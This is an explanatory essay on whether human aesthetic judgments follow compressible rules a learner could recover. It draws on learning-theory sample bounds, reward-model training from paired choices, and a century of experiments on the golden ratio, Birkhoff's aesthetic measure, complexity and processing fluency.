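# Are human aesthetic judgments compressible into rules that a learner can recover?

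## What would it mean to compress taste into rules?

An aesthetic judgment is a person's report of how beautiful, pleasing or well made something is, given as a rating or a choice between items. Psychologists in the field of empirical aesthetics have collected such judgments since the 1860s. Companies that build AI systems also collect them to train their models on what people prefer. People judge images, music, faces and prose easily but rarely agree on the reasons. It is an open question whether their judgments nevertheless follow a compact pattern that a person or a machine could learn from examples.

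Suppose a woman sorts 1,000 photographs into two piles, beautiful and not beautiful. A learner, meaning a person or program that forms a general rule from a limited number of judged examples, studies the piles and then tries to sort another 1,000 photographs as she would. Whether the learner can succeed depends on what kind of thing her taste is, and people who ask whether taste "follows rules" tend not to distinguish between three possibilities.

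### A rule, a function or a list

Her taste might come down to a statable rule, one that fits in a sentence or a short formula, such as "low sun, open water, no people". A statable rule must let a stranger with no feeling for landscape rebuild her piles, as this one would.

Many things that look like rules don't determine judgments on their own. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats explaining people's choices between texts as a compression task. A language model looks at the choices and writes a short list of principles from which a model should be able to reconstruct them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a list determines the choices by applying the same 30 principles in two ways. One method counted how many principles favoured each text, and the other gave the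 list to a language model as judge. The two methods picked the same winner only 73% of the time. The judge recovered 64.5% of the choices held back for testing and the count recovered 60.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A good part of the taste therefore comes from how the list is applied, most obviously when two principles conflict.

Some crafts have more written standards than others. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic design, agreement between designers was low on both typography (0.224, where 1 would mean identical rankings) and colour harmony (0.103), but it was about twice as high on typography. That fits the idea that typography has clearer rules. However, the typography question was about fidelity to a written description and the colour question was about looks, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

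Alternatively, a compact function of learned features might capture her taste even if no sentence does. A learned feature is a quantity that a program extracts from images because it helps with prediction, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, built a model of this kind from ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. The model represents each item with eight numbers and each person with four, and nobody could apply a person's four numbers by hand. It estimates those four numbers from 10 to 20 of the person's judgments, then predicts their judgments of other items, including images they have never seen. Its predictions were more accurate than the average rater's opinion, though often not by much. Personalizing the predictions raised their correlation with actual ratings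 by more than 0.12 on artworks, but only by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on photographs, even with 100 ratings to learn from.

The remaining possibility is that no rule summarizes the verdicts, and the learner can only store them one by one: photograph 1 is beautiful, photograph 2 is not. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, describes a program that does this. It makes no mistakes on the photographs it has stored, but its "explanation" is as long as the data, and it gives the same answer for every new photograph.

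These possibilities are easy to confuse. The woman's inability to explain her piles is not evidence that her judgments are a bare list, since they may follow a compact function that she can't put into words. And a program that sorts the next 1,000 photographs correctly hasn't necessarily produced a rule that anyone could write on a card.

### How many examples a rule costs

The description length of a rule is the number of binary digits, or bits, needed to write it in a language fixed beforehand, such as English, a programming language or a set of formulas. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a computer program's size after file compression. A list of the woman's verdicts takes 1,000 bits, one per photograph. A rule compresses the list if it reproduces every verdict and takes fewer than 1,000 bits to write.

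A short rule that fits a person's judgments is worth believing because short rules are scarce. There are 2^1000 ways to sort 1,000 photographs into two piles, but at most 2^100 rules of 100 bits. If the person had sorted the photographs by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one 100-bit rule matched every choice would be at most 1 in 2^900.

Learning theory turns this into a number of examples. Suppose the judgments contain no noise, and the learner picks any rule that agrees with every example it has seen. Kanade proves that the following number of examples is enough:

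m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of judged examples, H is the set of rules the learner will consider, |H| is the number of rules in that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the largest share of future photographs that the learned rule is allowed to misjudge, and δ is the probability that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a rule that misjudges more. The formula requires that some rule in H match the woman's taste exactly and that the examples be independent random draws from the same supply as the future photographs.

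For the proof, a rule is bad if it misjudges at least a share ε of all photographs. A bad rule gets one randomly drawn photograph right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets all m right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

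If H holds all rules of b bits, then ln|H| is b × ln 2, or about 0.693b. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the learner should be right on 95% of new photographs in 95% of attempts. A 100-bit rule then needs 20 × (69.3 + 3.0), or about 1,450 examples, and a 10,000-bit rule needs about 139,000. The rule "low sun, open water, no people" has 30 characters. At eight bits each, that is 240 bits, which requires about 3,400 photographs. With only 1,000 photographs, the guarantee covers rules of up to 67 bits, or 284 bits if the woman accepts one mistake in five.

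The bound also shows the problem with memorising. Lecture notes from the University of Washington solve it for the error, which is at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. For a 1,000-bit list learned from 1,000 photographs, that limit is 0.70. A guarantee of being wrong no more than 70% of the time is weaker than what a coin flip offers, since a coin would be wrong about half the time.

These figures are guarantees for the worst case, and a learner may succeed with far fewer examples. Higashi's model worked with 10 to 20 examples per person. It had already learned almost everything from other people's judgments and had only four numbers left to find, and its target accuracy was much lower than 95%.

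Noise increases the number of examples the learner needs. The woman would sort some photographs differently tomorrow, so even the best rule disagrees with some of her verdicts, and the learner has to settle for one that fits well. For this case, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a bound in which a rule's error on new items exceeds its error on the examples by at most √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). To keep that excess below 0.05, a 100-bit rule needs about 14,500 examples, ten times the noise-free figure. Halving ε now quadruples the number of examples needed instead of doubling it. Wilson also points out that the size that matters is the model's size after compression, so a neural network with billions of parameters can still be a fairly short rule if it compresses to a small file.

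A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "Like a Turner seascape" is a short rule for someone who knows Turner's paintings and a very long one for a program that has only pixels. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that one can always invent a language in which a favoured rule takes 3 symbols and its rival takes 100,000, so neither rule is simple in itself. The book's guarantee for short rules holds only if the learner chooses the language before looking at the examples. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that such guarantees are relative to the chosen model, so prior knowledge limits how far they can favour simplicity.

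An example from Kanade shows how much the choice of notation can affect the bound. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe each photograph, and the woman's rule has the form "these features together, or these, or these". In that notation the rule takes at most 600 bits, and the bound is about 8,400 examples. The same rule can also be written as a long chain of three-way alternatives joined by "and". A rule in that notation can take up to 8 million bits, which raises the bound to about 111 million examples. However, a program can quickly find a rule in the long form that fits the examples, while finding one in the short form is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. So even if a short rule exists, a learner may not be able to find it in practice.

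### Ratings, choices and the noise ceiling

The idea of finding the rules of taste by experiment goes back to Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the stimulus. Fechner called his approach aesthetics "from below". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, the researcher observes individual cases of liking and infers laws from them, whereas aesthetics "from above" starts with general laws and deduces how a person should respond. Fechner was opposing the deductive aesthetics of German idealism, according to Allesch (2014), in *An Early Concept of 'Psychological Aesthetics'*. He reported a decade of experiments in 1871 and published the two-volume *Vorschule der Aesthetik* in 1876. He had people choose among ten rectangles, and he had the public vote on which of two paintings was more beautiful, a vote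 that the New World Encyclopedia's *Gustav T. Fechner* regards as perhaps the first public opinion poll. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, points out that the search for lawful links between objects and liking would fail if preferences were completely idiosyncratic. But agreement alone would not show that such links exist, because people may agree as a result of similar experiences rather than anything in the object.

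Experimenters still collect judgments in two main forms. A rating places one item on a scale, such as 0 to 100. A paired choice records which of two items a person prefers. For example, Vico-Prieto, Cagigas and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental approach to the study of beauty*, gave students 1.5 seconds to pick the more beautiful of two versions of a painting adapted from Mondrian. Ratings show how much someone likes an item, but one person's 70 may be another's 50. Paired choices avoid this problem but carry less information, at most one bit per answer.

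Predictors of ratings are usually scored by variance explained, the share of the differences between ratings that the predictor accounts for. This is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared distances between each rating and the average rating. A predictor that always predicts the average rating scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For a straight-line prediction, variance explained equals the square of the correlation. Given 20 ratings per person, Higashi's model raised the correlation for facial attractiveness from 0.590 to 0.622, which raises variance explained from roughly 35% to 39%.

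No predictor can match people's ratings perfectly if those ratings are inconsistent. The best score possible given that inconsistency is called the noise ceiling, and experimenters estimate it by having the same people judge some of the items twice. If ratings from two sessions correlate at 0.8 and differ only by chance, then 80% of the variance is stable, and a predictor that explains 40% of the total variance has explained half of the stable part. (The stable part includes both taste that people share and taste peculiar to one person.) The same reasoning applies to the two piles. If the woman sorts her photographs again and 100 of the 1,000 change piles, then she misplaces about 5% each time, assuming every photograph is equally likely to be misplaced. The best possible learner would then match about 95% of either sorting.

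A model can predict people's judgments slightly better than their own earlier answers do, because those answers are noisy and the model averages out some of the noise. In one of Higashi's datasets, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen. Two halves of the arrangements used to train the model agreed with each other at only 0.309, but the model's predictions correlated at 0.338 with arrangements it had not seen.

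### From choices to a reward model

AI developers work largely with paired choices. Usually, as Findeis and colleagues describe it, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses from a language model and marks the better one. These records are called preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a score, and then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs.

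The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same. Training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula allows for noise, because the lower-scoring output still wins some of the time. But each output gets one score regardless of who is judging, so the formula doesn't distinguish disagreement between two people from one person's inconsistency.

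This procedure is attractive because nobody has to state a rule. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning traces the method to domains where rewards are hard to design by hand, and beauty and good prose are plainly among them. Developers who train a reward model are in effect betting that a compact function of learned features can capture taste. Preference data would not help with unjudged outputs if taste were only a list of cases. If taste came down to a rule that could be stated, developers could write it out, check it and correct it. But if taste fits a compact function and no statable rule, training can go well while developers do not know what their model has learned to optimize.

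Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) observe in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that reward models predict which response a judge will prefer but give no insight into why. Their method describes the difference between two responses using a small set of features with plain-language labels, an average of four of which apply to any given pair. Across seven datasets, those features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, so much of what such a model learns can be described briefly. Some of it is not what a developer would have asked for. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, responses with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often than others of the same length, and refusals won 31 points less often. Movva and colleagues can't say whether the formatting caused the votes or accompanied something else that users liked, but they note that a model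 can learn such a feature either way.

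## Is there a formula for beauty?

The shortest rule anyone has seriously proposed for beauty is a single number, the golden ratio, or golden section, which is about 1.618. A line is divided in this ratio when the whole is to the longer piece as the longer piece is to the shorter. A golden rectangle has sides in the same ratio. If people reliably preferred this ratio, anyone could predict their choices by measuring, and a learner would need to find only one number.

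According to Cain (2026), in *The rise of golden numberism*, nobody connected the golden ratio with visual art or architecture before about 1800, when a historian of mathematics mistakenly wrote that a Renaissance book had illustrated its use in buildings. In 1854 the German writer Adolf Zeising based a system of proportion on the ratio and found it in the human body and in masterpieces of art. Fechner (1876), in *Verschiedene Versuche, eine Grundform der Schönheit aufzustellen* ("Various attempts to establish a basic form of beauty"), objected to this kind of evidence because observers can choose where to measure a body or a building, and people favour the cases that fit their theory. He tested plain rectangles instead.

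### Fechner's ten rectangles

Fechner cut ten rectangles from white card, each with the same area as a square 80 millimetres on a side. He scattered them on a black board, in a new random arrangement for each person. Over several years he asked educated people, from about the age of 16, which rectangle pleased them most, leaving aside any use it might have. Often he also asked which pleased them least. Anyone who wavered between two cards gave each of them half a vote. His table, with men and women added together, comes to 347 votes for the most pleasing rectangle and 245 for the least pleasing:

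| Ratio of sides | Most pleasing | Least pleasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 (square) | 3% | 28% |
| 6:5 | under 1% | 20% |
| 5:4 | 2% | 9% |
| 4:3 | 2% | 2% |
| 29:20 | 8% | 1% |
| 3:2 | 21% | under 1% |
| 34:21 (golden) | 35% | 0% |
| 23:13 | 20% | 1% |
| 2:1 | 8% | 2% |
| 5:2 | 2% | 36% |

The votes show a real pattern, since the golden card came first, nobody rejected it, and liking fell off on both sides of it. But a learner who always guessed "golden" would get 65% of the votes wrong. Recording one choice among ten equally likely cards takes 3.3 bits. Someone who already knew each card's share of the votes could record each choice in about 2.5 bits on average. Knowing the group's preferences therefore shortens the record by just under a quarter.

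The choice of cards also inflated the vote for the golden one. *Golden rectangles (Fechner)* (2017), a blog post, points out that a person whose ideal was 1.67:1 had to pick the golden card because it was the nearest. Each card drew votes from a range of preferred ratios around it, and some ranges were wider than others. On the logarithmic scale that Fechner recommended for comparing ratios, the golden card's range is 1.5 times as wide as the 3:2 card's. Dividing each card's votes by the width of its range cuts the golden card's lead over 3:2 from 70% to about 13%.

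Fechner knew that the spacing was uneven and warned readers not to draw a curve through his table. He also put the golden card off centre so that people wouldn't choose it merely for being in the middle. He concluded that the golden rectangle and its neighbours were more pleasing than the rest, but he thought Zeising had overrated the ratio. He found that a slight lopsidedness spoils a rectangle far more than a large departure from 1.618, and that a horizontal line is clearly more pleasing when divided into equal halves than at the golden section.

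He also recorded how people behaved, and little of what they did suggests they were applying a rule. Most hesitated for a long time, some between three or four cards, and the few he tested again often chose a neighbouring shape the second time. Some chose the square on principle, saying the most regular shape had to be the most beautiful. One person said the square ought to be the most beautiful, but could not bear to pick it and chose another rectangle.

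### The spread behind the average

Later writers remembered the peak but overlooked the spread, which matters because the average can be near 1.618 even if nobody's preference is. Suppose ten people each draw the rectangle they like best. Five draw one of 1.24:1 and five draw one of 2:1. The average is 1.62:1, almost exactly the golden ratio, even though nobody drew a rectangle close to that shape.

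Vico-Prieto and colleagues recount that in 1903 Angier had nine people each mark, 72 times, where they would most like a horizontal line to be divided. Only two of them regularly chose the golden section. In 1908 Lalo had 29 people slide two squares over each other to form a rectangle they liked, and according to *Golden rectangles (Fechner)*, they showed no preference for the golden ratio. Lalo also repeated Fechner's procedure. The golden rectangle and its two neighbours were again popular, but 27% of people preferred a rectangle from one of the two ends of the range.

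The fullest early data come from Thorndike's *Individual Differences in Judgments of the Beauty of Simple Forms* (1917), in which 200 college students, nearly all women, ranked 12 rectangles from most to least liked. A rectangle of 1.83:1 had the best average rank, but only 15% of the students put it first, and another rectangle got slightly more first places, at 16%. The least liked rectangle came last for 54.5% of the students, but 4.5% liked it best of all. Only three of the 144 combinations of rectangle and position drew more than a quarter of the students. If everyone had agreed, 12 combinations would have drawn all of them. Thorndike complained that researchers who report only the average give "an impression of greater uniformity than exists".

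Thorndike's most popular rectangle was more elongated than Fechner's, but he also offered more elongated shapes, with ratios from 1.3:1 to 3.75:1 compared with Fechner's 1:1 to 2.5:1. GeoGebra's *the esthetic satisfaction of a golden rectangle* quotes Godkewitsch's 1974 conclusion that preference depends on the range of shapes offered. People tend to avoid the ends of a row of rectangles, so their average choice falls inside the range and shifts when the range does. The comparison of Fechner with Thorndike fits this account but can't prove it, because the studies differed in other ways. For example, Thorndike kept the heights equal, so his narrower rectangles were also smaller.

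The average also depends on who is asked. In *The Effect of Verbal Instruction and Artistic Background on the Aesthetic Judgment of Rectangles*, mean ratings of personal preference peaked around the golden section among people without art training and at the square among art students.

In 1980 McManus showed people rectangles two at a time to check whether each person's choices were consistent. Preferences across the group were weak, but individuals had strong, stable preferences that differed widely. This ruled out the explanation that people have little preference among rectangles and choose at random. McManus, Cook and Hunt (2010) found the same in 79 people, using a computer that also timed the responses. Two factors summarised most of the pattern, one for squares and one for rectangles. A person could score positively or negatively on each, so some people sought out squares and others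 avoided them.

This result is better for a learner than it looks, because a couple of numbers for each person may predict a good deal even though a universal ratio predicts little. The learner has to get those numbers from the person's own choices. McManus, Cook and Hunt measured many other traits, including the Big Five personality traits, tolerance of ambiguity, vocational type and artistic activities, and none of them correlated with taste in rectangles. They describe the variation between people as robust and "entirely unexplained".

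### Is anything left of the golden section?

In 1997 Höge repeated Fechner's experiment as closely as he could, with white cards of the same proportions on a black background. Fechner's report was too vague to copy exactly, so Höge ran three versions with slightly different methods. The golden rectangle was not the favourite in any of them. Höge considered whether a change in taste since the 1870s or the colour of the card could explain the difference from Fechner's result, but his paper, subtitled "its last funeral", concluded that the golden section hypothesis is a myth.

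Two more recent studies also found no preference for the golden section. Elliott, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *The Golden Section as Optical Limitation*, had 12 people compare Mondrian-style grid patterns with sections in five different ratios of area. No ratio stood out (p = 0.97), although a sample of 12 could easily miss a slight preference. Stieger and Swami, in *Time to let go?*, looked for a preference that people might have without being able to report it. They used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures together with pleasant or unpleasant words. The pictures were real works of art with the main object at the golden section, at the centre or at a three-quarter position. They found no automatic preference for the golden version.

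Not everyone dismisses the golden section. The psychologist Christopher Green reviewed more than a century of experiments on it in *All That Glitters* (1995). In a draft introduction from 1994, he wrote that the more careful studies had fairly consistently found some effect that needed explaining, despite repeated attempts to dismiss it as an artefact. He added that nobody had yet found an explanation that lasted.

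The best recent evidence on Green's side is *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness*, by De Bartolo, De Luca and colleagues (2021). They took 17 images, including photographs of people, statues, paintings, a line and a rectangle, and made three versions of each, with the main parts in a ratio of 1.5, 1.618 (the golden ratio) or 1.8. When 256 people chose between two versions at a time, they picked the golden version 53% of the time overall, 54% for photographs of people and 55% for paintings. For geometric shapes the figure was 48%, no different from chance.

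The overall result is statistically significant with 256 people (p < 0.001), but it is almost useless for predicting choices. Always predicting the golden version would be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The entire advantage came from comparisons with the 1.8 version, since people chose the golden and 1.5 versions equally often when comparing the two. Because 1.618 was the middle of the three values, the result could reflect either a preference for the golden section or a dislike of the stretched version.

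Photographs of people are also a problem because changing the ratio meant moving the navel up or down, and viewers may dislike a distorted body. In one photograph, the woman's proportions were not golden to begin with, and viewers chose her golden version only about 40% of the time against each of the two alternatives.

Vico-Prieto and colleagues got a similar result with their altered Mondrians, where students preferred a golden division to one at a sixth of the width but not to one in the middle. As further evidence for the golden section, they cite a 1997 experiment in which nearly half the participants chose the golden vase. The abstract of *The Vase on the Mantelpiece*, however, reports "absolutely no evidence" for the golden section across five tasks. Its participants, who placed vases on a mantelpiece, seemed to be looking for balance and went by the area of each vase, not its shape.

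On average, people probably have a mild preference for moderately elongated shapes, somewhere between 3:2 and 9:5. That would explain why Green's careful studies keep finding an effect that is never consistently centered on 1.618.

### Birkhoff's formula

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff tried to write a formula that would apply to every kind of object. His interest began at Harvard, where as an undergraduate he wondered what makes music melodious. In the early 1930s, according to *Birkhoff's Formula for Aesthetic Measure* (2012), he spent a year travelling to study the art, music and poetry of different countries. He published the result in 1933:

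M = O/C

An object's aesthetic measure M is its order O divided by its complexity C. *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited* (Phillips, Norman and Beers, 2010) explains C as the effort of attention the object demands and O as its harmony or symmetry. On this reading, beauty is the order a viewer gets for each unit of effort.

Birkhoff's formula has only three letters, but the hard part is defining two of them, O and C. In *Aesthetic Measure* he set out to define them separately "within each class of aesthetic objects", so anyone applying the formula would need separate definitions for polygons, vases, chords and verse.

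For polygons, C is the number of different straight lines on which the sides lie. O is a sum of points. A polygon gets one point for mirror symmetry about a vertical axis, one for looking firmly balanced, up to three for rotational symmetry, and up to two if its sides fit a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. It loses points for faults such as very small angles.

A square resting on one side gets 1 for mirror symmetry, 1 for balance, 2 for rotation and 2 for the grid, so its order, O, is 6. Its sides lie on four lines, which gives M = 6/4 = 1.5. A Greek cross, a plus sign with thick equal arms, has the same symmetries and also gets 6 for order. But its 12 sides lie on eight lines, so M = 6/8 = 0.75, half the square's score.

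The square is the top polygon on Birkhoff's scale. *Beauty* (2011) lists some of his other results: the major triad was the most pleasing chord, a Ming jar scored highest of eight vases, at 0.80, and the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" scored 0.83.

Fechner's table, published almost 60 years earlier, provides a test of the polygon scores. A rectangle loses one point because it has less rotational symmetry than a square, so the 3:2, 2:1 and golden rectangles all score 5/4 = 1.25, which is lower than the square's score. But Fechner's participants chose the golden rectangle as the most pleasing shape about 12 times as often as the square. The square, which they called dull and clumsy, drew 28% of the votes for the least pleasing shape.

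The psychologist Hans Eysenck, who worked from people's rankings of polygons in the early 1940s, proposed to multiply instead of dividing:

M = O × C

In Eysenck's version, complexity adds to the pleasure as long as order accompanies it. The square now gets 6 × 4 = 24 and the Greek cross 6 × 8 = 48, so the cross ranks above the square. Both formulas use order and complexity, but complexity lowers the score in one and raises it in the other. Eysenck's version does no better on Fechner's ten cards. They all have four sides on four lines, so C is the same for each, and the square still scores highest whether one multiplies or divides by it.

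Phillips and colleagues tried a version of Birkhoff's measure on richer shapes. They generated three-dimensional objects in sets of ten, from almost spherical to very knobbly, and asked 200 people to choose the most attractive object in a set. They measured complexity (C) as the surface's average distance from a sphere, and order (O) as how evenly the surface faced in all directions, as a sphere's does. The two knobbliest objects were the most popular, followed by the smoothest one. Birkhoff's ratio explained the popularity of the smoothest object but not that of the knobbly ones. Eysenck's product would have trouble with the smoothest object because it has very little complexity to multiply.

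They also had trouble with the word "complexity". The ten objects form a neat series when ranked by how much their surfaces vary, but they are about equally complex by description length, the measure used in the previous section, because much the same program generates all of them. A formula based on O and C can't be tested until someone defines both terms, and a researcher who defines them after seeing the choices can make the formula fit almost anything.

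They also observed that none of the 200 people refused to choose or complained that the task made no sense. People will name a favourite if a psychologist asks for one, so none of the experiments in this section shows how much people cared about their choices.

### The rule of thirds

Photographers learn a simpler recipe, the rule of thirds. They divide the picture into thirds with two vertical and two horizontal lines, and place the subject on one of the lines or where two of them cross. The first vertical line is close to the golden section, at 33% of the picture's width instead of 38%. In a print 30 centimetres wide, the difference is only a centimetre and a half.

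Experiments on where to divide a shape give the rule little support, because the best place changes with the shape. Fechner's participants preferred a plain horizontal line cut in half. When he varied the height of the crossbar on a cross, the best position divided the upright 1:2, or at one third. Thorndike's students ranked crosses and preferred a quarter of the upright above the bar. In the four paintings that De Bartolo and colleagues altered, the 1.8 version had the main division closest to a third, at about 36% of the width. It did worse than the golden version in two paintings, better in one and equally well in the other.

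In 2014, Amirshahi and colleagues tested the rule of thirds in photographs and paintings. Thirty people judged how well photographs followed the rule, and the researchers also computed a score from the parts of each picture most likely to catch the eye. Ratings of beauty correlated only weakly with these people's judgments and not at all with the computed score. By the computed score, highly rated photographs and a large set of paintings followed the rule about as poorly as photographs that plainly broke it.

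Fechner anticipated this difficulty. He observed that a circle looks better inside a square than around one, and that the same form can please or displease depending on the forms near it. He hoped there would be far fewer laws of combination than combinations. A rule that specifies only the subject's position in the frame leaves out those laws.

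## Do complexity, symmetry and ease of processing predict liking?

The golden section and Birkhoff's formula tie beauty to measurements of an object. Psychologists later proposed laws based on how much an object excites a person, how easily they take it in, or how much they learn from it. Such a law could be short even though no single proportion pleases everyone.

### Berlyne's inverted U

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, explained liking through arousal, or alertness. He proposed that complex, new or surprising things raise arousal. A moderate rise activates a reward system in the brain, and a larger rise also activates an aversion system that counteracts the reward system. Liking therefore increases with complexity up to a middle level and then falls, forming an upside-down U. On this theory, Eysenck's formula fits the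 rising side of the curve and Birkhoff's fits the falling side.

In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) asked whether the curve describes individual people or only their average. They made 144 grey images with a program that filled a square with progressively smaller circles, hexagons, squares or triangles. Thirty people saw each image for one second and rated how much they liked it, then went through the images again to rate their complexity. The size of an image's compressed file, a rough measure of its description length, correlated at 0.95 with people's complexity ratings.

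Average liking across all 30 people followed the inverted U. The researchers then used a program to sort people with similar ratings into groups, and two groups fitted best. Average liking fell as complexity rose in a group of 20 (a correlation of −0.79) and rose with complexity in the other ten people (0.87). The groups agreed on which images were complex, so they differed only in taste. A model with a separate straight line for each group fitted the ratings better than a model with one inverted U for everybody.

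That comparison is biased towards the two-group model, because the program formed the groups from the same ratings used to test the model. The opposite slopes can't produce the U by themselves, because the average of straight lines is a straight line. In the paper's regression, liking falls by 0.285 per unit of complexity in the larger group and rises by 0.434 in the smaller one, which gives an almost flat line for all 30. The bend in the average must come from bends within the groups. So the U may be partly real, but it would have misled anyone trying to predict whether a particular person prefers more or less complexity.

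A larger study, *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* (Spehar, Walker and Taylor, 2016), did find the U in individuals. In it, 278 students saw random textures at nine levels, from rough and finely detailed to smooth. About half liked the middle levels best, about 20% liked smoother textures more, another 20% liked rougher ones more, and 10% had no clear preference. A rule that people like the middle levels best would therefore be wrong for about half of these students. In a second experiment, people's preferences stayed much the same across different types of image, and two factors accounted for more than 80% of the variation between people. As with McManus's rectangles, a learner could do well with a couple of numbers per person.

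The evidence for the inverted U is strongest in music. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from 115 years and judged 50 compatible with it, five mixed and two incompatible. But they tested for a "segmented" U, so a steady rise can count as the left side of the curve and a steady fall as the right. In their own experiment, *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people heard five pieces ten times each. Liking rose in a straight line with familiarity, which they counted as consistent with the U or a segment of it. A theory that allows for a rise, a fall or a hump is hard to contradict, so 50 out of 57 is weaker support than it seems.

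A U-shaped curve can fit the results of individual experiments loosely. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* (2019), a straight line described people's liking for melodies about as well as a U did. In *Subjective judgments of rhythmic complexity in Parkinson's disease* (2019), the U for rhythms was statistically significant but explained only 16% of the variance, in both patients and healthy people.

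### Ease of processing

In 2004 the psychologists Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that beauty depends on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. They argued that this ease feels good and that the person experiences the feeling as a quality of the object. This would explain why people prefer symmetrical, rounded, high-contrast and familiar things, which are all easy to process.

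The theory implies that liking falls as complexity rises. Twenty of the 30 people in Güçlütürk's experiment fit this prediction, and the other ten contradicted it. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (2024) notes that studies disagree in the same way, with some finding that liking falls with complexity, some that it rises, and some that it follows an inverted U. A blank white room is also a counterexample, because it is very easy to take in but gives hardly any pleasure.

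Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, tested fluency with a neural network trained to recognise objects, not to judge beauty. They measured efficient processing by sparsity, which is high when a few units respond strongly and most are at rest. The network processes an image in a series of layers, from simple edges to whole objects, and the researchers measured sparsity in 15 of them. They then found the weighted sum of the 15 values that best predicted people's average ratings. This sum explained 25% and 28% of the variance in two sets of face photographs, 26% in abstract paintings and 14% in figurative paintings.

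These figures are respectable for a network that was not trained on beauty ratings, but they don't show that things look more beautiful when they are easier to process. A single layer explained only 3% to 5% on average. Sparser activity went with higher ratings in some layers and lower ratings in others, whereas fluency theory predicts higher ratings in every layer. Dibot and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that the brain may weight ease differently at different stages of processing. With 15 weights free to vary, though, the model could fit any pattern in sparsity that correlates with beauty, whether or not ease is the cause.

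Sparsity added little to the paper's highest figure, 47% for abstract paintings. A model based only on which features were active in the network already explained 46%. Sparsity added much more for faces. In the larger set of photographs, features alone explained 4%, while features and sparsity together explained 29%.

Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, treated an image as easier to process if a brain would use less energy on it. They estimated that energy by counting the active units in a similar network as it processed each of 4,914 photographs of objects and scenes. People tended to prefer images that activated fewer units, but the correlation between active units and liking was only −0.16. Weighting each layer separately raised the variance explained to 13%, and the predictions then correlated at 0.37 with people's average ratings. Predictions made the same way from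 untrained networks with random settings correlated at between 0.15 and 0.29. Much of the predictive power therefore seems to come from properties of the images that affect any such network, whether or not it has been trained.

Tang and colleagues also used brain scans of four people who had viewed these photographs. The strongest correlation between liking and activity in a visual area was −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variance in liking. They explain the blank room with an idea from another of Berlyne's models, in which tedium lowers liking while growing familiarity raises it. They didn't measure tedium, so they tested only half of that explanation.

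### Beauty as a sign of learning

A third group of theories treats pleasure as a reward for learning. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes that an observer's brain compresses what it sees and hears. In his theory, the observer finds something beautiful if its description is short given what they already know, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. He calls this shortening "compression progress".

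Suppose a woman's brain needs 1,000 bits to store a fugue when she first hears it. By the third hearing she has noticed that one theme keeps returning, so 600 bits are enough. The 400 bits saved measure her progress, and she enjoys the discovery. A plain scale takes only 50 bits from the start, so she has almost nothing to discover. Radio static takes 1,000 bits however often she hears it. Interest therefore peaks between the scale and the static, which explains Berlyne's curve without relying on arousal.

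Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan combined ease and learning in a model of aesthetic value in 2022. Leaving out a constant, it can be written as

A = w₁r + w₂ΔV

Here A is how much a person values an object at a given moment. The immediate reward, r, is larger when the object better fits what the person's senses already expect. ΔV is how much the object, by adjusting those expectations, changes the reward the person can expect from future objects. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. A familiar object has a high r, and a new but learnable one has a high ΔV. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, explains that the model can produce both the inverted U and the preference for fluent objects, which had seemed to be competing laws. She adds that Brielmann and Dayan designed it for sights and sounds, so it leaves out much of what makes literature pleasurable,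 such as character and plot.

A taste can be compressible even when the images it favours compress badly, though these theories make it easy to confuse the two kinds of compressibility. The ten people in Güçlütürk's smaller group preferred images that compress badly, but their taste as a group was very compressible, because their average liking rose with compressed file size (a correlation of 0.84). An equally short rule described the larger group, whose average liking fell as file size rose (−0.85).

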